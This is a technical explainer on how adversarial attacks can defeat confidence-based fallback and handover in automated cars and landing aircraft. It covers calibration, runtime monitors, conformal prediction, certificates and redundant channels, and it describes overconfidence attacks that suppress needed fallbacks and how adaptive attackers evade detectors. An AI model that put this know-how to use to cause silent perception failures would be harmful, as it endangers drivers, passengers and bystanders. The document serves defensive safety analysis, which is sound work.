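# Adversarial robustness of confidence-based fallback and handover in autonomous vehicles and aircraft

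## How a confidence score triggers a fallback or a handover

Automated cars and aircraft rely on neural networks to perceive their surroundings. A neural network is a program that engineers train on labelled examples, here mostly camera images, until it can estimate where the lane, the runway or other traffic is. Some estimates are wrong, so many designs give each one a confidence score, which is the perception system's numerical rating of how reliable that estimate is. Higher uncertainty means lower confidence. A low score can trigger a fallback, in which a simpler or more cautious mode takes control, or a handover, which returns control to a driver, pilot or remote operator.

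A confidence-based fallback or handover only helps if wrong outputs tend to come with low scores. Research on adversarial attacks, which are deliberate manipulations of a model's input, gives reason to doubt that they always do. Small changes to an image can cause large errors in a network's output, and attackers can manipulate the score too. How much protection remains depends on the steps between the camera and the controls. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides this chain into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. The understanding stage produces the score, and a runtime monitor then uses it to judge, during operation, whether to rely on perception.

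### One frame in a lane-keeping car

OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance program. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes its network, which combines the current camera frame with a memory of earlier ones. The network outputs the left and right lane lines, a predicted path for the car, and a confidence score for each line, which is the probability that the detection is right. The planner averages the two lines and the path, using the confidence scores as weights. The car therefore follows the middle of the marked lane when the lines are clear and relies more on the predicted path when they are doubtful. This is a kind of fallback, but it happens gradually rather than at a set confidence threshold.

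Jiao and colleagues added a confidence threshold. When overall confidence falls below it, their version uses a second network that also estimates how far off each lane point may be, then draws the lane bounds more conservatively and adapts the speed.

Neither version involves a handover in the strict sense, because OpenPilot's driver has to supervise throughout. Cars built to *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) do hand over control. The regulation covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. If the lane markings disappear at roadworks, for example, the car must issue a "transition demand" as soon as it detects the loss, because missing markings are on the regulation's list of unplanned events. A transition demand is a takeover request, an alert for the human to resume control, and it must escalate within 4 seconds.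 If the driver still does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It brakes to a standstill with its hazard lights on, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s².

In ten seconds on a motorway at 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres if it does not slow down, and then about another 160 metres while braking. The automation keeps steering throughout, using whatever perception it has left. The ten seconds begin only when the car detects a problem. If the perception model outputs two clear lane lines with high scores where there are none, the car has no problem to detect unless data from another sensor or a map conflicts with them.

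### One frame on approach to a runway

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to find known runway points, such as the four corners, in each image and to estimate a standard deviation in pixels for each point. A solver then calculates which aircraft position and attitude would put the points where the network found them, giving uncertain points less weight. A navigation filter can combine the resulting position and attitude with data from other sources, as in the landing system in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026).

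The software checks the estimate for consistency before anything uses it. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates, while position and attitude together make six unknowns, so two spare numbers remain to test whether the corners are consistent with one another. The software projects the real runway back into the image from the estimated position and measures how far the network's corners lie from the projected ones, scaled by the reported standard deviations. It rejects the frame if the total mismatch is too large. Valentin and colleagues adapted this test from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect a faulty satellite. They did not want to rely on the network's uncertainty alone, because a model can be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images.

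In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) compute a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a chosen probability even if the check for faults has missed one. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest error that the operation can tolerate, the vision system counts as unavailable and navigation falls back to secondary instruments. This seems a cleaner design than a cut-off on a confidence score, because both quantities are in metres and it is hard to convert a confidence of 0.7 into metres. However, the method depends on a list of expected faults. Without one, the bound would be infinite, because corner errors that together mimic a different aircraft position leave no mismatch to detect.

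### Where the scores come from

The simplest source of a confidence score is the model's own output. A classifier gives each possible label a number, with the numbers adding up to one, and the largest serves as the score. An object detector attaches a similar number to each box it draws. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used a cut-off of 0.695 for a runway detector, computed to optimise a detection metric that balances reporting false runways against missing real ones. This is a normal way to tune a detector, but the metric doesn't account for how much harm a wrong runway would cause.

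Disagreement is another source. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe two common versions. A deep ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and runs the same frame through it several times, switching off random parts on each pass. Either way the spread of the answers becomes the uncertainty:

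$$\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t - \bar{\mu})^2$$

where $\mu_t$ is the answer on pass $t$, $\bar{\mu}$ the average answer and $T$ the number of passes. If three passes put the left lane line at 1.70, 1.75 and 1.80 metres from the car, the standard deviation is about 4 centimetres. If they put it at 1.35, 1.75 and 2.15 metres, the average is the same and the standard deviation is 33 centimetres. The price is computing time, which is short when the planner updates its path twenty times a second.

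A score can also measure how far an input is from the training data. In one such method, which Ledda and colleagues tested, the network learns a central point for each class in its internal representation, and an input far from all of these points gets a high uncertainty. Computing the score takes a single pass through the network.

Output probabilities mostly reflect ambiguity in the image, such as a worn line, whereas disagreement and distance are meant to show that the training data included little like the current scene. But all of these methods use the same camera frame that produced the output. Even five networks in an ensemble work from one image, so anyone who can change that image has some influence on all five.

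### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it agrees with the observed share of correct outputs: of all the detections with a score of 0.8, about 80 percent should be right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts $n$ outputs into $M$ groups by score and compares, in each group $B_m$, the share of correct outputs with the average score:

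$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Take an invented batch of 100 lane detections.

| Average score | Outputs | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 24 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent.

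The number is an average over a batch, so it does not guarantee anything about a single frame, and five outputs in the top group are wrong despite their score of 0.95. A well-calibrated model can also be useless. Valentin and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who announces the same chance of rain every day; the forecasts are calibrated if that chance matches the yearly average. They therefore also ask for sharpness, meaning narrow predictions where justified.

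The absolute value in the formula also matters for safety, because it discards the direction of the error. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports an attack that raised the error from 9.03 to 13.54 percent by lowering confidence, even in a model with adversarial training (training on manipulated examples). Inflated scores on wrong outputs could raise the error by the same amount, and they would be much worse in a car.

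### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A threshold on a confidence score is only one type of monitor. Dario and colleagues sorted monitors by what they observe and built one of each type for runway detection.

An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, light, speed) in which the system is designed to work. One such monitor for landing aircraft takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and compares them with a standard approach cone, whose limits include a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway and an angle of no more than 4 degrees to either side.

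An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs that are unlike the model's training data. The version for runway images measures each frame's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. It flags the frame if any of these is extreme compared with the training set.

Both can run before the perception model does. A monitor of the model's own behaviour can run only after the model has started, because it examines the output or the values inside the network. Such monitors include confidence thresholds, ensembles and checks that successive detections are consistent. Dario and colleagues call this out-of-model-scope monitoring, and their version compares values near the end of the network with those it recorded for correct detections.

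For example, Hodge and colleagues describe a Chinese traffic sign as outside the operating domain of a car for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training images barely cover it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well enough.

Manipulated inputs usually resemble this last case. Dario and colleagues count adversarial attacks among the causes of errors on inputs that look like ordinary training data, and they rely on the monitor of the model's behaviour to catch them. However, the attack can also change that monitor's readings. The operating-conditions monitor uses other sensors, so someone who controls only the image cannot affect it, but it also cannot detect changes to the image.

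### Who receives control

For road vehicles the answer depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, SAE J3016, runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | What happens when perception fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The driver, with help on steering, speed or both | The driver corrects, having watched the road all along |
| 3 | The system, within its operational design domain | The driver takes over on request; if nobody does, the system stops the car |
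| 4 | The system, within its operational design domain | The system brings the car to a safe state by itself |
| 5 | The system, without such limits | As at Level 4 |

UN Regulation No. 171, as published on EUR-Lex, treats Level 2 systems as support for a driver who must keep supervising. It allows only systems at Level 3 and above to let the driver disengage.

The safe state is called the minimal risk condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Under this regulation, an operator on board or at a remote site may tell the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary vehicle proposes, but may not drive it. For these vehicles, "calling a human" therefore means asking for advice. Under China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026,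 which the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026, a Level 3 car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre if the human does not take over. The name for the safe state is not yet settled. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and a summary by a security company, AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, calls the end state in those rules a "mitigated risk condition".

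An aircraft on approach cannot stop. Its equivalents are the secondary instruments, and a pilot who can break off the landing and climb away.

### Two errors and two attacks

A monitor errs when it accepts a bad output (a missed fallback) or rejects a good one (a needless fallback). Dario and colleagues measure missed fallbacks as residual hazard, the share of dangerous images that the monitor accepts, and needless fallbacks as availability cost, the share of safe images that it rejects.

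With a threshold of 0.70, the two upper groups of the 100 lane detections above pass. They include 11 of the 22 wrong outputs, and the car falls back needlessly on 9 correct ones. With a threshold of 0.90, only 5 wrong outputs pass, but the car falls back needlessly on 33 correct ones. No threshold removes both errors, so the designer has to decide how many needless fallbacks to accept in order to let fewer wrong outputs through.

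Now suppose someone raises the scores of the 11 wrong outputs in the lowest group to 0.95 and changes nothing else. The network is still right 78 times in 100, but all 22 wrong outputs now pass the 0.70 threshold, and the only fallbacks left are the 9 needless ones. The expected calibration error triples, to about 17 percent. This is an overconfidence attack, which manipulates the input to lower reported uncertainty so that a needed fallback does not start. An underconfidence attack raises reported uncertainty so that needless fallbacks start. Ledda and colleagues describe the two in standard computer security terms. Overconfidence attacks damage integrity, because users can no longer trust what the system accepts, and underconfidence attacks damage availability, because a system that rejects everything is useless.

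If glare, fog or a strange road layout has already caused a wrong output, an attacker only has to lower the reported uncertainty enough to prevent a fallback or handover. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) demonstrates attacks on uncertainty that leave every prediction unchanged. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) also treats the uncertainty measure as a target separate from the prediction. A test that counts only misclassifications would miss attacks that change only the uncertainty.

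Whether an underconfidence attack is dangerous or only a nuisance depends on the fallback. The United Nations regulation allows a car to end its minimum risk manoeuvre by stopping in its own lane on a motorway. Jiao and colleagues found that OpenPilot's confidence in both lane lines correctly dropped when a patch of road surface was manipulated. The planner then gave more weight to the predicted path, as designed, but the patch had also distorted that path, so the car still drifted.

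### What attackers are assumed to control

Studies differ in what they assume an attacker can do, and their results mean little without that information. A digital attacker can alter the image data that reach the model, usually within a limit on how much each pixel may change. Ledda and colleagues assume this kind of attacker. The assumption suits a study of a model's worst case, but on a real vehicle the attacker would need access to the connection between the camera and the computer.

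A physical attacker has no such access. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, the attacker cannot break into the software or modify the victim's car, and can only change the scene in front of its cameras. But the attacker knows the driving system and can collect data with a car of the same model. A physical attack is harder because anything placed in the scene has to work across changing distances and angles.

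An adaptive attacker knows about the monitor and takes it into account. Both digital and physical attackers can be adaptive, because the term refers to the attacker's knowledge rather than access. Adaptation can determine whether an attack succeeds. Ledda and colleagues describe a dropout-based detector that had caught 96 percent of manipulated images, until a later attack evaded it with a 98 percent success rate, though the changes to the images had to be large. The road patch that lowered OpenPilot's confidence came from work that predates the monitor Jiao and colleagues based on that drop. Their result therefore shows that the drop reveals an attacker who ignores the confidence score, but not whether it would reveal one who takes the score into account.

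### From an announced failure to a silent one

Normally, when perception fails, the confidence score falls and an alert sounds. The driver may respond late or badly, but at least knows that something is wrong. A successful overconfidence attack causes a silent failure, in which perception still fails but no alert warns the driver.

Level 3 drivers depend on that alert because, under the United Nations regulation, they may be watching something on the car's display, which must switch off automatically when the takeover request begins. Without a request, the display stays on. The car checks that the driver is available by at least two signs, such as blinking or a head movement within the last 30 seconds, but a person absorbed in a film can pass that check. At Level 4 there may be nobody to notice the drift. At Level 2 the driver should be watching and may notice it without an alert, but how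 well people do so is a question for experiments.

Aviation has its own name for a silent failure, hazardous misleading information, and a formula for its probability. Bruvik and colleagues write it as the chance that two things happen together:

$$P_{\text{HMI}} = P\bigl(|\hat{x}-x^*| > \ell \ \text{ and } \ \|r\| < \tau\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the estimated position, $x^*$ the true one and $\ell$ the alert limit, while $r$ is the mismatch from the consistency check and $\tau$ its threshold. The expression gives the probability that the position error exceeds the alert limit but the check still passes. To keep this probability below a fixed maximum, engineers add up its value under each listed fault, weighted by how often that fault occurs. They can at least try to estimate that frequency for a mislabelled corner or a patch of glare, but there is no comparable figure for an attacker who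 chooses when the fault occurs.

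## Theory: what calibration can guarantee against an attacker

Calibration error is an average over many frames, but an attacker needs to manipulate only a few. Suppose a car's perception model processes one million frames, reports a confidence of 0.99 on each and is right on 99 percent of them. Its calibration error is zero. An attacker then manipulates 50 frames that the model would have got right, making all 50 outputs wrong while confidence stays at 0.99. Accuracy falls by 50 in a million, so calibration error rises from 0 to 0.00005. A fallback that triggers when confidence drops below 0.9 would miss all 50 errors.

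Nobody would notice a change of that size, because about 10,000 of the outputs were wrong anyway and, if those errors are independent, their number varies by chance by about 100 between batches. The 50 frames matter much more on the road. At twenty frames a second, the million frames take almost 14 hours and the 50 take two and a half seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels 90 metres. A planner that combines several frames can tolerate an occasional wrong one, but probably not 50 in a row.

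Manipulating a given share of the frames can change the calibration error by at most twice that share, whatever happens on those frames. Even a very good calibration error of 0.01 allows about 10,000 confident errors in a million frames, so a fallback needs a guarantee about the manipulated frames themselves.

### Detecting manipulated inputs

If a monitor could recognise manipulated frames, their confidence scores would not matter. However, Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered image is not much easier than working out what it really shows.

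The proof concerns a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance ε on a given image if it labels the clean image correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within ε. The distance can be any metric, such as the largest change to any pixel value.

Tramèr used such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given an image that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2, the classifier first runs the detector and uses its label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that one's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean image lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The label is correct because any image the search can find is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from the clean one, and the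 detector never gives a wrong label within that distance.

This classifier is useless in practice because searching all those images with a neural network would take too long. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields an equally slow detector at ε, which rejects an image if any neighbour within ε/2 gets a different label.

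Tramèr's classifier takes too much computation to run, but it still gives a reason to doubt claims of very robust detectors. Researchers know of no way to turn extra computing time during operation into robustness. They seem to lack data instead, and Tramèr's classifier needs no more data than the detector did. A report of a very robust detector therefore also implies a breakthrough in classification, though such reports usually don't mention it.

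Tramèr compared the reported robustness of 14 detectors with that of the best classifiers at half the distance. In 12 cases, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For example, Miller and colleagues reported in 2019 that a detector had 75 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This implies a classifier with 75 percent robust accuracy at half the distance, where the best one reached 30 percent. Raghuram and colleagues reported good results on handwritten digits for changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks rather than an adaptive attacker, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

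The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust detection. People have no trouble with slightly altered pictures, so robust classifiers, and therefore robust detectors, can presumably exist. The theorem also allows detectors to withstand changes twice as large as classifiers can, and certified results match this closely: one certified classifier reached 39 percent on CIFAR-10, and a certified detector reached 37 percent for changes twice as large. A detector may still catch an attacker who does not know about it. The definition of robustness starts from a clean image that the detector labels correctly, so the theorem does not apply to a frame where fog has already caused a wrong output and the attacker only raises that output's score.

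### From a score to a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer and its score with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. It works with any model. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect $n$ labelled frames that the model did not see in training. For each, compute a score for how badly the model's output fits the true label. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
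2. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off $q$. With 99 frames and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is the 90th.
3. For a new frame, compute the same score for every possible label. The prediction set consists of the labels that score at most $q$.

The set then covers the true label $Y$ with a known probability:

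$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

A hypothetical traffic-light classifier has $q = 0.85$, so a label enters the prediction set if its probability is at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.96 to red, 0.03 to amber and 0.01 to green, the set contains only red. If it gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the set contains red and amber.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 99 calibration frames and the new one is equally likely. The new frame's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it is among the lowest 90 is 90 percent.

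A handover rule could have the car act when the set contains one label and fall back when it contains several or none. A finer rule would fall back only if the labels call for different actions, so the car would brake if the set contained red and amber, since both mean braking. Both rules bound the share of missed fallbacks, which a confidence threshold does not. A set that contains only a wrong label has missed the right one, and the set misses the right label on at most a share $\alpha$ of all frames.

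This bound is weak at the usual settings. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and twenty frames a second, it allows an average of two wrong frames every second. A designer can choose a smaller $\alpha$, but not one below $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of labelled calibration frames, so an error rate of one in a million requires about a million of them. The guarantee is also an average over all frames. If only half of the frames produce a single label, up to 20 percent of those labels can be wrong at $\alpha = 0.1$.

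### How manipulation breaks the guarantee

An attacker changes the new frame but not the calibration frames, so the new score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, found that coverage falls drastically under changes too small to see. If the right label drops out of the set and a single wrong label remains, the car acts on the wrong label. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, showed that imperceptible changes can also enlarge the sets, even if the attacker does not know which error rate the designer chose. Under the rule above, larger sets cause needless handovers.

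Robust versions restore coverage for changes up to a fixed size ε. For each label, they compute the lowest score that any image within ε of the received frame could have, and keep the label if that score is at most $q$. The clean frame is one of those images, so every label in its prediction set stays in the robust set. In practice, one can compute only a lower bound on the lowest score, and a loose bound keeps almost every label.

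Massena and colleagues use networks whose output cannot change faster than the input. The score of a label then changes by at most a known constant $L$ times ε, and the estimate takes one subtraction:

$$\underline{s}(x,y) = s(x,y) - L\,\varepsilon$$

On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Massena and colleagues' prediction sets contained 111 labels on average at a coverage target of 90 percent. An older method, which processes about a thousand noisy copies of each image, returned all 1,000 labels and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012 seconds for the new method. However, the new method needs a specially built network and covers only changes measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). Massena and colleagues also found a mathematical mistake, repeated in a second paper, in an earlier bound on how far coverage can fall under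 attack.

Zargarbashi and colleagues instead add random noise once to every calibration image and to the new one. The noise blurs the difference between a clean image and a slightly altered version, so coverage can fall only by a limited amount. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker can move the image by a distance of at most $r$, coverage of at least $\beta$ on clean images still leaves at least

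$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

under attack, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.25$, a designer who wants 90 percent under attack has to calibrate for 96.3 percent.

The guarantee requires larger sets. On CIFAR-10 they contained 2.7 labels on average for a distance of 0.06, 3.7 for 0.25 and 5.3 for 0.5, and at 0.75 they contained all ten. The last jump probably comes from the small calibration set. With about 200 images, calibration could not target an error rate below about 0.5 percent, but 90 percent coverage at 0.75 requires a target of 0.3 percent. With more images, the jump would occur at a larger distance, but the sets would still grow steadily before it. The set also depends on the random noise, so the same frame may produce one label on one pass and three on the next, and a handover rule would have to smooth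 out this variation.

The same paper tests the method on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, by having it mark every part of an image that might show a pedestrian. The method could miss up to 15 percent of the pedestrian pixels on average. Pedestrians filled 1.6 percent of the image area, but the ordinary method marked 19 percent, and the robust version marked 25 percent for a distance of only 0.06. A car that braked for everything in the marked area would be stopped most of the time.

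Calibrating on manipulated images is a remedy that needs less computation. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, did this with a target of 90 percent, and coverage stayed between 88 and 92 percent over a range of attack strengths, but not outside it. A designer who does not know the attack's strength cannot hit the target exactly. Adversarial training made the prediction sets much smaller. They tested only one simple attack, so the result is encouraging but not a certificate.

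### Certify or fall back

A certificate in this field is a check that approves an output only if no change to the input, up to a given size, could alter it. This suits a fallback rule because the car can act on approved outputs and fall back on the rest. The standard method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and counts the answers. It works with any model but needs about 2,000 passes per image, or 40,000 a second for a car camera that takes 20 images a second.

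In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) replace most of that work with a quick check. They tune it on unlabelled images so that, on average, in at most 5 percent of cases it approves an output that an attacker has changed. The system can use the check alone or run the full certificate on the outputs it refuses. The table compares results on ImageNet, but the methods use different networks, so small differences mean little.

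| Method | Distance covered | Passes per image | Guarantee under attack | Images on which a strict rule falls back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massena and colleagues | 0.02 | 1 | 90% coverage on average | No figure; 111 labels per set |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025 | 0.06 | 1 | 90% coverage on average | 86% |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026, quick check alone | 0.14 | 51 | At most 5% false approvals on average | 44% |
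| The same, with the full certificate as backup | 0.14 | 829 | At most 5% false approvals on average | 28% |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.14 | 2,000 | Holds for each approved image | 30% |

The strict rule requires a single label from the conformal methods and an approval from the others. These percentages are for ordinary images, without an attack. No driver would accept a car that hands over on 28 percent of frames, let alone 86. ImageNet exaggerates the problem because many of its 1,000 classes look alike, and a classifier for a few dozen road signs should do better.

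An approved output can also be wrong. Randomised smoothing approved 70 percent of the images, but only 56 percent were both approved and correct, so one in five approved outputs was wrong even without an attack. The certificate guarantees that a small change to the image would not alter the answer, which can be true of a wrong answer too.

These guarantees hold for any change an attacker makes to a frame within the size limit, but all except those from randomised smoothing are still averages over the clean frames. Zargarbashi and colleagues note in the 2026 paper that their guarantee does not apply to any particular input, class or subgroup. A limit of 5 percent allows 50,000 false approvals in a million frames, a thousand times the 50 frames described at the start of this section. An attacker who can choose when to attack can wait for the frames on which the check is weakest.

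### Certified detection of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution monitor also compares a score with a threshold, and attackers can push that score in either direction. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that two existing detectors resist attacks in one direction but remain vulnerable in the other. Their detector scores many noisy copies of each image and uses the median and spread of those scores. It performed well in both directions, but it was tested only against particular attacks.

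A certified detector has a guaranteed limit on how confident the model can become when an unfamiliar image is changed within a set bound. The usual measure of such detectors is the AUC, the chance that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. It is 100 percent for a perfect detector and 50 percent for random guessing. The guaranteed AUC is calculated by assigning every unfamiliar image the highest confidence the certificate allows.

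In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) compared certified detectors on CIFAR-10, assuming an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 1 percent of its range. The two best detectors, including their own, had an AUC of almost 99 percent without an attack and a guaranteed AUC of about 60 percent under attack. Actual attacks lowered their own detector's AUC to 83 percent, so its worst-case AUC is between about 60 and 83 percent.

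A fallback operates at a single threshold, where the certificate guarantees even less. With a threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar images, the detector by Franco and colleagues accepted 5 percent of unfamiliar images without an attack and 35 percent under attack, and the certificate could not rule out an attack that raised this to 100 percent. A second certificate in the same paper works with any network and gave a guaranteed AUC of 89 percent, but it requires 10,000 noisy copies of each image and counts any certified distance above zero, however small.

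A certified limit on false alarms can hold even while an attacker causes the detector to miss most unfamiliar inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents a detector that updates itself during operation and has such a limit, and tests it against an attacker who knew how it worked and controlled the unfamiliar inputs. The limit held at every attack strength, and the false-alarm rate fell from 5.8 to 4.5 percent. But the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector caught also fell, from 61.5 to 0.4 percent. In a car under such an attack, the certificate would still limit needless fallbacks, but almost every needed fallback would fail to start.

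### Physical changes and video

The certificates above cover only small changes to pixel values, and physical changes are larger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. The largest distance in the results above is 0.75, at which the sets already contained every label. So none of those guarantees covers even one such pixel, and a sticker on a road sign can change hundreds. A guarantee that limits the change in each pixel value to 1 percent would also exclude these changes.

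Tramèr's theorem does not extend to stickers and patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels it covers, which is not a proper metric. The proof needs two steps of size ε/2 to stay within ε, but two small patches in opposite corners of an image add up to a difference that no single small patch can produce. Researchers have developed separate certificates for patches, and Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for patches.

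Weather and lighting change the whole image. One response is to allow the distribution of images to differ from the calibration data by a chosen amount. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies this to images with fog and other corruptions. In fog, the smallest allowance tested was enough to meet the guarantee. But as one of the two allowances grows, the prediction sets quickly expand until they contain nearly every label. A designer can estimate a suitable allowance for fog from recordings of fog, but has no recordings of an attack that hasn't been seen yet.

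Video violates exchangeability even without an attacker, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A thousand calibration frames from one drive cover 50 seconds of one road and count for little more than a single example. A manufacturer could restore exchangeability by taking one frame from each of many drives. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would then require about a million drives, and the guarantee would apply to one random frame of a new drive, not to the drive as a whole. An error rate of 0.1 percent allows 1,000 wrong frames in a million, which could be scattered over 14 hours of video or occur in one 50-second stretch.

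Some conformal methods are designed for sequences, and Qian and Xing mention one by Bastani and colleagues (2022) that allows for an attacker. Such methods usually adjust their cut-off as the correct answers arrive, but a car on the road rarely receives them.

A manipulated sign affects every frame in which the camera sees it, so the errors occur in consecutive frames and cannot be treated as independent. If a check misses 5 percent of manipulated frames, the chance that it misses ten views of the same sign in a row could be close to 5 percent. If the misses were independent, the chance would be about one in ten trillion.

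## Theory: when a second channel adds protection

A check that misses a manipulated sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next nine. Designers therefore add a second channel, a separate path from a sensor to a decision, hoping it will be right when the first is wrong. Suppose each channel fails on one demand in 10,000, where a demand is an occasion when the car needs a correct decision. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on one demand in 100 million.

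Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that makes the other channel fail too. These common-cause failures occur on 0.05 × 1/10,000 of demands, or 5 in a million. That is 500 times the failure rate for independent channels, but still a twentieth of the rate for one channel alone. Failures among the remaining 95 percent that happen to coincide add less than 0.01 in a million, so eliminating them would barely change the total.

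A gain of 20 is in line with experiments on conventional software. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cites a NASA-funded test of missile-detection programs and a programming competition with thousands of entrants. On average, adding a second program made failure 10 to 100 times rarer. One explanation for the limited gain is that separate teams make similar mistakes because the same parts of the problem are hard for everyone.

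### Hard scenes and chosen scenes

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give a formula for this effect. They apply it to programs that detect computer intrusions, but it works equally well for road scenes. If $P(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$, and $\theta_A(x)$ and $\theta_B(x)$ are the chances that channels A and B fail on it, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + \text{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

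where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average failure rates. The covariance is positive if the two channels find the same scenes hard. For example, suppose that 1 percent of scenes are hard, and that each channel fails on one in 100 of those and never on the rest. Each still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. But they fail together once in a million, 100 times as often as the averages suggest, even though their failures within any given scene are independent.

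The covariance can also be negative. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that deliberately different channels could in theory do better than independent ones. This would happen, for example, if one channel failed mainly at night and the other mainly in heavy rain.

When faults are random, the weather and the road determine $P(x)$, but an attacker can choose $x$. Someone who can make any scene hard raises the joint failure rate in the example from one in a million to one in 10,000 without tampering with either channel. If both channels always fail on some scene, an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly, however rarely it occurs by chance. Years of driving data in which two sensors seldom fail together are therefore weak evidence that they will seldom fail together under attack.

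Some security specialists reject probabilities altogether because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that probability is the right way to express the defender's uncertainty about which attack will come next. That seems correct, but $P(x)$ is then a guess about an opponent. They advise measuring each detector separately on each type of attack. A detector that misses 1 percent of attacks on average may miss every attack of one type, and attackers can switch to that type.

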